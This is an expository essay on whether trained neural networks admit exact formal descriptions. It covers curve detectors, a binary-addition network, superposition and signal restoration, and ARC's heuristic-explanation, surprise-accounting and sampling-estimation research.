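Their argument starts from training, which moves each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss on the examples. The loss depends only on the network's final answers, so one neuron that combines a main function with two minor ones can score as well as three neurons with one function each, and better if neurons are scarce. Weights can take any value, and the loss doesn't favour the values at which a neuron would match a textbook definition. The parts of a trained network should therefore respond by degrees,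 overlap with one another and have minor functions besides their main ones. A short definition such as "this neuron detects curves" omits these details. If they affect the network's answers, the definition is only roughly true, and correcting it means adding exceptions until it is about as long as the list of weights.

The last step is the most doubtful. The omitted behaviour might be harmless, or it might follow a short rule of its own.

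### Exact laws for units, approximate laws for concepts

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave an early and careful version of this view about the human mind. Connectionists modelled thought with neural networks, while their rivals modelled it with programs that manipulate symbols, each standing for something like a word.

Smolensky separates two levels of description. The conceptual level consists of the concepts that people consciously use when they think about a task. The subconceptual level consists of a network's individual units, whose activations follow exact equations. He proposes that a complete, formal and precise description of intuitive thinking is generally feasible only at the subconceptual level.

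Suppose each unit in a network stood for one concept, and the weight between two units reflected how closely people associate them. Smolensky thinks such a network might explain how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge grammar, because its units only add up numbers and apply a simple function. He concludes that concepts must correspond to complicated patterns across many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. In one model of English verbs, for example, "go" is a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The network's equations describe how one unit affects another, so an analyst has to work out how one whole pattern affects another, and can usually do so only approximately.

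Smolensky still thinks conceptual-level descriptions are useful, but expects them to be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Recent interpretability research provides examples of each. The account of the John neuron is incomplete because it explains what the neuron does but not when it fires. The description "detects V shapes" is informal. The rotation formula for addition modulo 113 is imprecise because it leaves a little of the network's output unexplained.

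He also explains why a network might appear to follow strict rules that it does not contain. Its weights act as soft constraints, each of which can be outweighed by others. When nearly all of them favour the same answer, the network behaves as if it followed a rule, but when they conflict, it departs from the rule in ways that cannot be predicted from the rule alone.

Smolensky aimed to formulate this hypothesis, not to prove it, and he called his motive for pursuing it a hunch. Part of his reasoning may be wrong. He inferred that concepts are spread across units because he thought a network with one concept per unit would be too weak, but if Cammarata's recent counts are even roughly right, most neurons in some very capable language models have one main meaning. Such a neuron can still lack an exact definition, so Smolensky's hypothesis could be true even if this argument for it fails.

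### Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply

In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended the symbolic side. They held that thought has a level of symbols, where complex representations have parts just as sentences have words. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", which is easy to explain if both thoughts combine the same parts by the same rules.

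*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarises a dilemma posed to connectionists. If networks only associate representations that have no internal structure, they cannot account for much of cognition. If they process structured representations, they are just one way to implement a symbolic program, and studying them reveals nothing new about thinking.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that discovering features finer than concepts would not help to decide between the two sides, because symbolic theories use such features too. In one of many examples from phonetics, English speakers add an "s" sound to "cat" and a "z" sound to "dog" because the vocal cords vibrate for "g" and not for "t". Few speakers could name this feature, which linguists call voicing, yet the rule that uses it is an ordinary symbolic rule.

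Smolensky and his opponents agreed that his hypothesis would be wrong if networks merely implemented symbolic programs that were exact and complete at the conceptual level. He added that simulation alone does not show this. A symbolic program can simulate any network, but its symbols then stand for weights and activations, not concepts. Bates's compiled networks show that a neural network can implement an exact program, but not whether training produces such networks.

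However, a system can implement an algorithm exactly even if its parts are imperfect. The voltages in a computer chip vary, and no transistor is a perfect switch, but engineers still describe the chip exactly as a set of logic gates because its design stops small errors from adding up. A neural network with inexact parts could therefore still have an exact program, depending partly on how large the errors are and whether they accumulate.

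### What a curve detector responds to

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested in unusual depth whether the simple label "curve detector" fits a group of neurons in InceptionV1. This network applies each of its early neurons at every position in an image. Ten neurons in layer 3b respond to curves, each most strongly at a different orientation. Cammarata and colleagues claimed that these neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany them, that they do so across a wide range of sizes, colours and textures, and that together they cover all orientations. They also claimed that the neurons have no meaningful secondary function, which contradicts the idea that learned parts do additional work beyond their main function.

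To see how precisely each neuron responds to orientation, they used a method from neuroscience, measuring tuning curves. They varied the orientation of curves in natural images and recorded the activations. Each neuron's response follows a bell shape, peaking at its preferred angle and fading gradually on either side, and as one neuron stops firing another starts. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no curve detector therefore has to choose a cut-off.

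The results for artificial drawings were less regular. Simple drawn curves raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. But changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see shifted the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the detectors "fragile and non-robust". A smooth bell-shaped formula would therefore fail to predict much of the neuron's exact behaviour, even on drawings that contain only a curve.

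They studied the neuron 3b:379 most closely. It fires in about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing the activations. Images that activated the neuron strongly nearly always contained a curve. Such images are rare, though, and the many weak activations add up. When each image counts in proportion to the activation it causes, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the total.

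Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45 per cent to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. When they traced which neurons in the previous layer had contributed, they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none, and they suggest that in these cases the neuron is a "superhuman curve detector". They may be right, but the suggestion makes it harder to test whether the neuron detects curves. Human labels cannot be the standard if the neuron finds curves better than people do, and using the network's own activations instead would make the neuron a curve detector by definition.

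Some responses clearly fall outside the label. The neurons react partially to straight edges and angles. They also prefer curves with small lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible explanations for this "combing". Many useful curves may come with such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Combing might also help to detect fur, or it might be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. When Cammarata and colleagues used the neurons to trace curves in photographs, combing produced unwanted perpendicular lines along the traced edges.

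The ten neurons are also not the only parts of the network that detect curves. They leave gaps at some angles, and neurons that respond to two orientations help fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found more curve detectors in these gaps that were not apparent in any individual neuron. In the next layer, one neuron looks like a curve detector with odd secondary responses but turns out to detect the tops of cups and pans. Cammarata and colleagues give it as an example of how subjective such labels can be.

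### Building a curve from lines

The weights explain many of these extra responses. The earliest layers detect short edges at particular angles, later ones combine the edges into lines and small curves, and layer 3b combines those into larger curves. A curve detector receives inputs from a small grid of positions. A detector for a rainbow-shaped arc has positive weights from rising lines on the left of the grid, flat lines at the top and falling lines on the right, so a complete arc excites it at all these positions at once. Curves facing the opposite way inhibit it. The other detectors in the family have the same arrangement of weights, rotated.

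A toy version of the neuron shows why its response is graded. It has five positions along an arc, where the line should be at −60, −30, 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Each position contributes 1 for a line at exactly the right angle, falling evenly to 0 for a line 45 degrees off. The neuron adds up the contributions and subtracts 1. A complete arc scores 5 − 1 = 4. A flat line matches the middle position perfectly and its two neighbours by a third each, so it scores 0.67. Two straight lines that meet at the top, at −45 and 45 degrees, match four positions by two thirds each and score 1.67, even if the corner itself contributes nothing. The description "adds up the matches along an arc" is a step closer to the weights than "detects curves" and, unlike it, predicts the partial responses to edges and angles.

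Researchers used this account to rebuild the detectors by hand. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a short Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the hand-written detectors with the learned ones on artificial curves and finds that they activate similarly across a range of sizes and orientations. The hand-written neurons did less well than the learned ones on colours and textures.

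Nobody seems to have settled how much of the network's performance the replacement preserves. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI* that the original circuit had around 50,000 weights and that inserting the hand-coded neurons "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. His open problems include how much performance such a replacement can recover and how well people can hand-code detectors that handle colour.

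A short program that can replace 50,000 weights is strong evidence that the circuit contains a real regularity, but weaker evidence that the regularity is the whole mechanism. The learned detectors have to work on photographs, where curves come in many colours and textures, and the hand-written version lacks some of the weights that make this possible. Those weights might follow a few more short rules that nobody has written down yet, or they might be thousands of small adjustments that no short set of rules can describe.

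### A network that added without logic gates

A sceptic might blame any imprecision in how a network detects curves on the lack of an agreed definition of a curve. Binary addition avoids this objection because it is exactly defined, and engineers build circuits for it from logic gates. In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Primozic (2023) trained small networks to add two eight-digit binary numbers and expected to find such a circuit inside.

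Primozic had reason to expect the neurons to act as logic gates, because networks trained on other logic problems had used theirs that way. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, another of Primozic's posts, explains that a weighted sum with a threshold can compute all 16 logic functions of two inputs except XOR and its opposite. Primozic had designed a special activation function that lets a single neuron compute XOR too, and used it in the first layer of the adding network.

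The carry is the difficult part of binary addition. Adding 1 to 11111111 sends a carry through all eight digits, so Primozic thought the network might need at least eight layers, but a network with three layers and 422 weights learned to add perfectly.

The network's first-layer weights doubled from one digit to the next and were nearly the same for the two numbers being added. A neuron might multiply four successive digits by 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Since each binary digit is worth twice as much as the one to its right, the weighted sum is proportional to the total of the two numbers. The network thus converts the digits into a single quantity and adds them in one step. Audio equipment uses the same principle to turn stored digits into a voltage.

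The network then has to turn the total back into digits. As the total rises by 1 at a time, its units digit switches between 0 and 1 at every step, its twos digit at every second step, its fours digit at every fourth step, and so on, so each digit is a regular wave. In one of Primozic's examples, the network adds 75 and 214. The total is 289. Its 32s digit is 1 because that digit is 1 for totals from 32 to 63, from 96 to 127, and so on up to the range from 288 to 319. Its units digit is 1 because 289 is odd, and the other digits are 0, apart from the 256s digit, for which the network has no output. The network therefore gives 00100001, or 33, which is the correct result for eight-digit addition, without a carry at any step.

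The first-layer neurons produced smooth waves with several of the required periods, and the later layers combined them and pushed the results towards −1 and 1, which stood for 0 and 1. Smooth waves can cause errors near the point where a digit switches, because they are close to zero there. In an idealised version with a pure sine wave, the 128s digit should be 1 at a total of 255, but the wave's height is only 0.012. Multiplying by 200 and applying tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, raises this to about 0.98. If earlier errors had lowered the wave by 0.02, the same step would have given about −0.9, and the digit would have been read as 0.

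This network contains a simple program that adds the numbers as quantities and then finds each digit from a wave. A researcher who looked only for logic gates would have found none and might have concluded that the network contained no program. The example is evidence against the assumption that networks use the parts engineers would choose, but not against formal description in general. It is also only one small network. Its special activation function looks like a single cycle of a flattened sine wave, which makes wave-based solutions easy to learn, and Primozic periodically rounded weights during training to make the pattern clearer.

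Large networks may not use binary arithmetic either. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* reports that language models represent numbers with a group of circles, rather than as points on a line or binary digits.

### Many AND gates in the same neurons

Superposition gives a more general reason to expect approximate gates, because it makes them inexact even when the task is pure logic. A simplified version of the random-subset construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows where the errors come from.

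In one example, 2,000 neurons are used to estimate "A and B" for every pair of 1,000 yes-or-no variables, which form 499,500 pairs. Each neuron's subset includes any given variable with a probability of 10 per cent. The neuron counts the true variables in its subset and outputs ReLU(count − 1), which is 0 unless at least two are true. Two variables A and B appear together in the subsets of about 20 neurons, and the average output of those neurons is the estimate of "A and B".

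| True variables | Correct answer | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.0 |
| A, B and two others | 1 | 1.2 |
| A and two others | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and five others | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and ten others | 0 | 1.0 |

The estimate is exact when A and B are the only true variables. Every other true variable adds about 0.1 to it, because that variable appears in about a tenth of the neurons that A and B share. With ten others true, "A without B" looks the same as "A and B". Estimates for particular pairs also vary around these values, because 20 neurons are a small sample.

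Greater accuracy requires more neurons. If p is the probability that a subset includes a given variable, each extra true variable adds an error of about p. Two variables share about n·p² of the n neurons. Halving p halves the error but leaves each pair with a quarter as many shared neurons, so keeping 20 requires four times as many neurons in total. The published construction also has to handle inputs that share neurons, which is one reason its size grows with the number of variables. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that such savings are limited, because a network that computes k outputs of this kind needs at least on the order of √(k·log k) neurons.

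The construction closely matches Smolensky's picture. Each neuron follows an exact rule, but a concept such as "A and B" corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and follows its rule only approximately, though a short calculation gives the size of the error. The theory shows that such networks are possible and efficient, but not that training produces them.

### Why computer chips stay exact

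Electronic circuits also have imperfect parts, but they keep errors from accumulating by correcting them at every step. In TTL, an older family of five-volt chips, a gate must output at most 0.4 volts for "false" and at least 2.4 volts for "true". It must treat inputs up to 0.8 volts as false and inputs of at least 2.0 volts as true. A signal can therefore shift by up to 0.4 volts between gates, and the next gate will still produce a clean output. Because of this correction, which engineers call signal restoration, signals can pass through thousands of gates in a row and still match the truth table.

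The sigmoid AND gate described earlier restores signals, but the ReLU AND gate does not. The difference grows in a tree of gates, where each gate combines the outputs of two gates below it. Here every input should be 1 but is 0.99.

| Layers of gates | ReLU gate | Sigmoid gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (inputs) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.9918 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.9921 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.9922 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.9922 |

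After six layers, the ReLU tree's error is 0.64, so its output for "true" is closer to the value for false. The sigmoid tree's error settles at about 0.008, however deep the tree is. In the sigmoid tree, starting values above about 0.83 move back toward true, but lower values move toward 0, and inputs of 0.8 become nearly 0 after four layers.

The ReLU figures describe the worst case, in which the errors in all 64 inputs have the same sign. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical size of 0.01, they would partly cancel and the typical error after six layers would be 0.08. The ReLU gate also handles "false" better than "true", because any two inputs that add up to less than 1 give exactly 0.

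A network can compute in superposition and still correct the errors this introduces. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* adds error-correction layers to its construction, which let a network of width d imitate even very deep logic circuits of width about d^1.5. A trained network could therefore in principle run an exact logical program on inexact, overlapping gates.

### Whether training rewards restoration

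Training rewards restoration only where it lowers the loss. The clearest case is a yes-or-no fact that the network must preserve over many steps. A recurrent network that adds two 100-digit numbers must track the carry through 100 steps, and if each step enlarged the error, the network would soon give wrong answers. This fits the tidy clusters and grids that MIPS found in many small recurrent networks. The later layers of Primozic's network also made its waves squarer, which brought the outputs closer to their targets.

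Training also discourages restoration. To restore signals, a gate needs a steep response, which requires large weights, and weight decay penalizes these. The sigmoid gate's weights, for example, are ten times those of the ReLU gate. The flat parts of the response curve also slow down training, because small changes to the weights there barely affect the output.

Restoration also destroys information. A gate that turns both 0.9 and 0.97 into 0.99 erases the difference between them. That is useful for a carry, but harmful for a curve detector if later layers use the strength of its response as a measure of how well a shape matches. The bell-shaped tuning curves suggest that InceptionV1 keeps this information, at least as far as layer 3b.

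Shallow computations have little need to correct small errors. In the single-layer modular-addition network, small errors in the scores matter only if they change which answer comes first. Similarly, a language model chooses one token from a fixed list at each step, and its next step begins from that exact token. A model that works out a long sum in writing can therefore remove small internal errors at every token, even if nothing inside it behaves like a digital gate, although a wrong token is passed on just as exactly as a right one.

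Restoration most likely appears in some places and not in others. Exact programs should be easiest to find where discrete facts pass through many steps, and hardest in perception. The examples above are consistent with this, but they are few and most of the networks are tiny.

### Approximation with a stated error

Even where a network does not restore its signals, an approximate description can be formal. The vague claim that a neuron is roughly an AND gate can be replaced by a theorem about the ReLU gate, which says that for every positive ε, if each input is within ε of 0 or 1, the output is within 2ε of the correct AND. Smolensky would still class this description as imprecise at the conceptual level, but it puts a precise bound on the error.

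Such statements differ in how well they combine. The ReLU gate's bound doubles at each layer, so it soon stops guaranteeing that true and false can be distinguished. The sigmoid gate keeps outputs within 0.05 when inputs are within 0.1, which satisfies the next gate's condition. This restoration makes the guarantee hold at any depth, so descriptions of the individual gates can be combined into a description of the whole network.

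Mathematicians can also include the approximation in the definition of a part, so that what looked like an imperfect copy of an exact structure fits the definition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* does this with "approximate cosets". On a twelve-hour clock, the hours 1, 5 and 9 form a coset, a set of numbers spaced evenly all the way round. A clock with 113 hours has no such set with steps larger than 1, because 113 is prime. But 14 × 8 is 112, only one short of 113, so at frequency 14, adding 8 to a number moves it almost one full turn. The numbers 17, 25 and 33 therefore land close together at that frequency and behave nearly like members of one coset. The paper reports that neurons activate only on approximate cosets, and that networks of different designs combine them in the same way.

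Curve detectors are harder to treat this way. For drawn curves, the angle and radius are exact numbers, so researchers could state a range of activations for each combination. The range would be wide, though, because the detectors are sensitive to tiny changes. For photographs, researchers would first need to define which ones contain a curve.

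## The view that a formal account must include statistics and error

A guarantee about a network has to allow for the worst case, which can be far from the typical one. In the six-layer tree of ReLU gates, for example, the worst-case error was eight times the typical one. The typical figure is usually more useful, though it depends on an unproved assumption that the errors are independent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants formal accounts of neural networks to include such estimates. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by Jacob Hilton, calls an account of this kind a heuristic explanation. Researchers start by assuming the network has no structure, then revise their estimate of its behaviour whenever someone points out some structure.

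On this view, a network can have a rigorous account without containing a clean algorithm. Suppose a circuit consists of a recognisable rule plus thousands of small weights that follow no pattern. Anyone trying to decompile the network would think those weights still needed explaining. A heuristic explanation could state the rule, treat the small weights as random numbers of a certain size, and calculate how much they disturb the output on average. It would then include the claim that those weights have no further structure.

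### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

Proving that something has no pattern requires ruling out every possible pattern. ARC's post compares this difficulty with several problems outside machine learning, such as proving that a tenth of the digits of pi are 0. The digits look random, which suggests that this is true, but a proof would have to rule out any pattern that eventually favours some digits over others.

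The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Tripling an odd number and adding 1 always gives an even number. If the halvings that follow behave like coin tosses, there are two on average before the next odd number, which is typically about three quarters of the previous one. This is a good reason to believe the conjecture, but a proof must show that no starting number is an exception.

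ARC's third comparison is a gas spreading across a room. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, analyse a small version with 15 balls on a frictionless pool table. All the balls start on the left half, moving at one metre per second in random directions. Nobody can feasibly track the probability of every possible arrangement as the balls collide. But if the positions and velocities of different balls are independent, each ball soon has an almost exactly even chance of being on either half. After 20 seconds, the chance that most of them are on the left is therefore about 50 per cent. A proof would have to show that the collisions do not somehow send the balls back to the left half.

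The same difficulty arises inside a network. In InceptionV1, researchers can see from the weights that an early curve detector excites a later one. To guarantee how the later neuron responds, they would have to prove that no other neuron acts as an "anti-early curve detector" and cancels the effect. In practice, they assume that no such neuron exists unless they find one. ARC wants to make this assumption explicit and calculate with it, because the worst-case errors in a proof add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

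### The presumption of independence

Christiano and colleagues call the basic assumption the presumption of independence. If we can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know of no connection between them, we estimate the probability that both are true as P(A) × P(B). We can revise the estimate if we later find a connection.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this over every x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

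But the two events are connected. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance, because if x is not a multiple of 3, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, compared with a third of the time for an ordinary number. Larger primes have similar but smaller effects.

| Connections taken into account | Estimated twin primes below a million |
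|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,490 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,250 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1 per cent of the truth, but the first correction made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any method of heuristic estimation, because a valid argument can cover one connection but not another that offsets it.

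The method can also fail completely. For pairs of consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, the presumption of independence again predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues note that the argument assigns probability 1 to the false claim that infinitely many such pairs exist. That probability accounts only for chance, not for the possibility of an unnoticed connection.

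Mathematicians and physicists often reason like this informally. Christiano and colleagues wanted to formalise such reasoning with a counterpart to a proof checker. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and either accepts the proof or gives no verdict. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always return a best guess. They listed six conditions that a good estimator should meet, including that it be consistent with proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments and presume independence unless an argument suggests a connection.

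Simple estimators fail. One takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose A and B are complicated statements about which nobody can prove anything. Exactly one of four cases is true: both statements are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. The midpoint rule gives each case a probability of one half, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. In the doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman was still seeking a unified framework and found little earlier work on formalising such arguments.

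These accounts lack an agreed formal system, which is a serious objection to calling them formal. Researchers can use a proof checker to settle whether a proof is valid, but they have no such procedure for settling disagreements about a heuristic argument. ARC has responded by developing ways to score an explanation without first defining which arguments are valid.

### Surprise accounting

The method that ARC calls surprise accounting scores an explanation in bits. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly guessing a fair coin toss carries one bit. The score is

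total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts how many things in the explanation had to be true for no apparent reason, so it grows as the explanation becomes more detailed. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs.

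With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss that happened to come up "true", so the surprise is 256 bits.

The first clue is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log2(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each of the 15 connections in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that come from the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both connections have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125 if the AND and OR gates are random. The chance that both halves are false therefore falls from 0.25 to about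 0.219, so the final gate outputs "true" with probability of about 0.781. The remaining surprise is 91.17 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which take 7 bits to describe. Since "not both" means the same as "at least one is false", the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true and no surprise remains.

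| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Each added detail has to save more bits than it takes to state. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and saves 15.08, so it is barely worth including until the last pattern is added, which takes 7 bits and saves the remaining 91. A list of all 256 outputs would leave no surprise, but it would gain nothing overall because it takes 256 bits to state. The score therefore penalises both vague explanations and those that only record the behaviour. ARC compares it to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to balance a model's fit against its number of parameters.

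The best explanation here is a proof, but an explanation does not have to be one. If the circuit were a cryptographic hash function, designed to scramble its inputs, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the outputs as random. Likewise, if a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation unless someone finds another explanation with a lower total.

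ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Hilton had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying its opposite into the bottom half, so he knew that little else could remain to be found. For a trained network, the amount of selection is the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights, which is much harder to measure.

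### Estimates that compete with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a test that is easier to apply. People usually estimate a network's average output by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and taking the mean. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an algorithm working from the weights can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. The algorithm also receives an explanation of the network, which can be about as long as the list of weights. Since the explanation could simply contain the answer, the full version of the principle requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

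ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. The term has no formal definition, but the main rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, a first analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and a hundred random inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average close to 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, because the test covered only a hundred inputs. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

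This strictness is meant for rare behaviour that tests are unlikely to reveal. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million runs in total.

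The clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs, networks made only of layers of neurons. Their method calculates how the weights change the distribution of activations from one layer to the next. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the network. After several layers the distributions are no longer exact bell curves, so the method tracks cumulants, statistics that begin with means and covariances and continue with measures of departure from a bell curve.

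With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 for four. At eight layers, the versions that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. At such low probabilities, sampling does worse than guessing zero.

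ARC and the company AIcrowd then ran a public contest on the problem. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling. The first phase used random networks 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. To give methods like ARC's a better chance, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, which closed in October 2026.

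*Predicting a network without running*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, describes a team that replaced every approximation in the standard formulas with its exact value and found that even this ideal version would have placed only about fifth. The successful samplers did use the weights, however. Some worked out which neurons were nearly always on or off and concentrated their computation on the others. By jamesrahenry's measurements, formulas stop beating sampling at about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, and somewhere beyond 48 layers in networks 1,024 wide. The first phase therefore shows that ARC's current methods do worse as networks get deeper, but it is weak evidence against the principle, which concerns the best possible method.

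Random networks are also the easiest case for the presumption of independence, because their weights are independent. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and an estimator has to account for this dependence.

### AlgZoo and the 432-weight network

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on four families of simple tasks. ARC offers it as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

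| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully explained |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less explained |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly explained |

The smallest network has to pick the smaller of two numbers, x0 and x1. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. Its two neurons end up with ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1), and whichever is above zero gives the answer. The trained network does nearly the same. The difference between its two output scores is a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are positive numbers that vary between six regions of the input plane. In four of the regions, the relative sizes of a0 and a1 guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a0 and a1 need to be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

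This small mismatch causes the network's errors. ARC used its size to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for similar precision. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the easy regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, and so counts the network as fully explained. The explanation consists of a simple algorithm, the network's deviation from it, and how often the deviation matters.

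Checking regions one at a time becomes impractical as networks grow. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

In the 432-weight network, ARC identified what 5 of the 16 neurons compute. One approximately stores the largest number seen so far, leaving out the latest. Others do similar calculations with a different number left out. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 neurons, and most neurons in the trained network have no known counterpart in it. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not account for how the errors in its approximate descriptions build up. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

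Outsiders have made some progress. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one reader described four of the neurons with a formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, that explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in their activations. Another reader found that the network represents position as a kind of rotating angle. ARC asked in response whether the second account could yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, using correlations deduced from the weights rather than observed in examples. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk abstract from August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling on such networks as surprisingly difficult.

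A 99.2 per cent fit would have counted as a success in many circuit studies. ARC's stricter test shows how much such a description can leave out, but ARC's own methods have not yet passed that test on a network with 432 weights.

### Errors that give no warning

A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of the error, as with the consecutive primes. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, one of the researchers on the random-network project, concedes that such estimators can perform terribly when an assumption fails. But he argues that there is always some structural reason for the failure, and that adding this reason to the explanation would correct the estimate. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle.

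The history of mathematics gives some support to the principle, but the principle does not help someone who has a wrong estimate and has not yet found the reason. They can discover the mistake by running the network if the behaviour is common, but no practical number of runs would reveal a mistake in the estimate for a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Such rare events are the main reason for wanting these estimates.

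Deliberate concealment makes the problem worse. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide structure in this way, no efficient search of them would find it. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. Winer says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

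### Whether an estimate is an explanation

Another objection is that even an accurate number does not provide understanding. ARC partly agrees, and expects that a full explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so that only an algorithm could use it. Such an explanation would not reduce the network to a shorter description whose parts mean something to a reader. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

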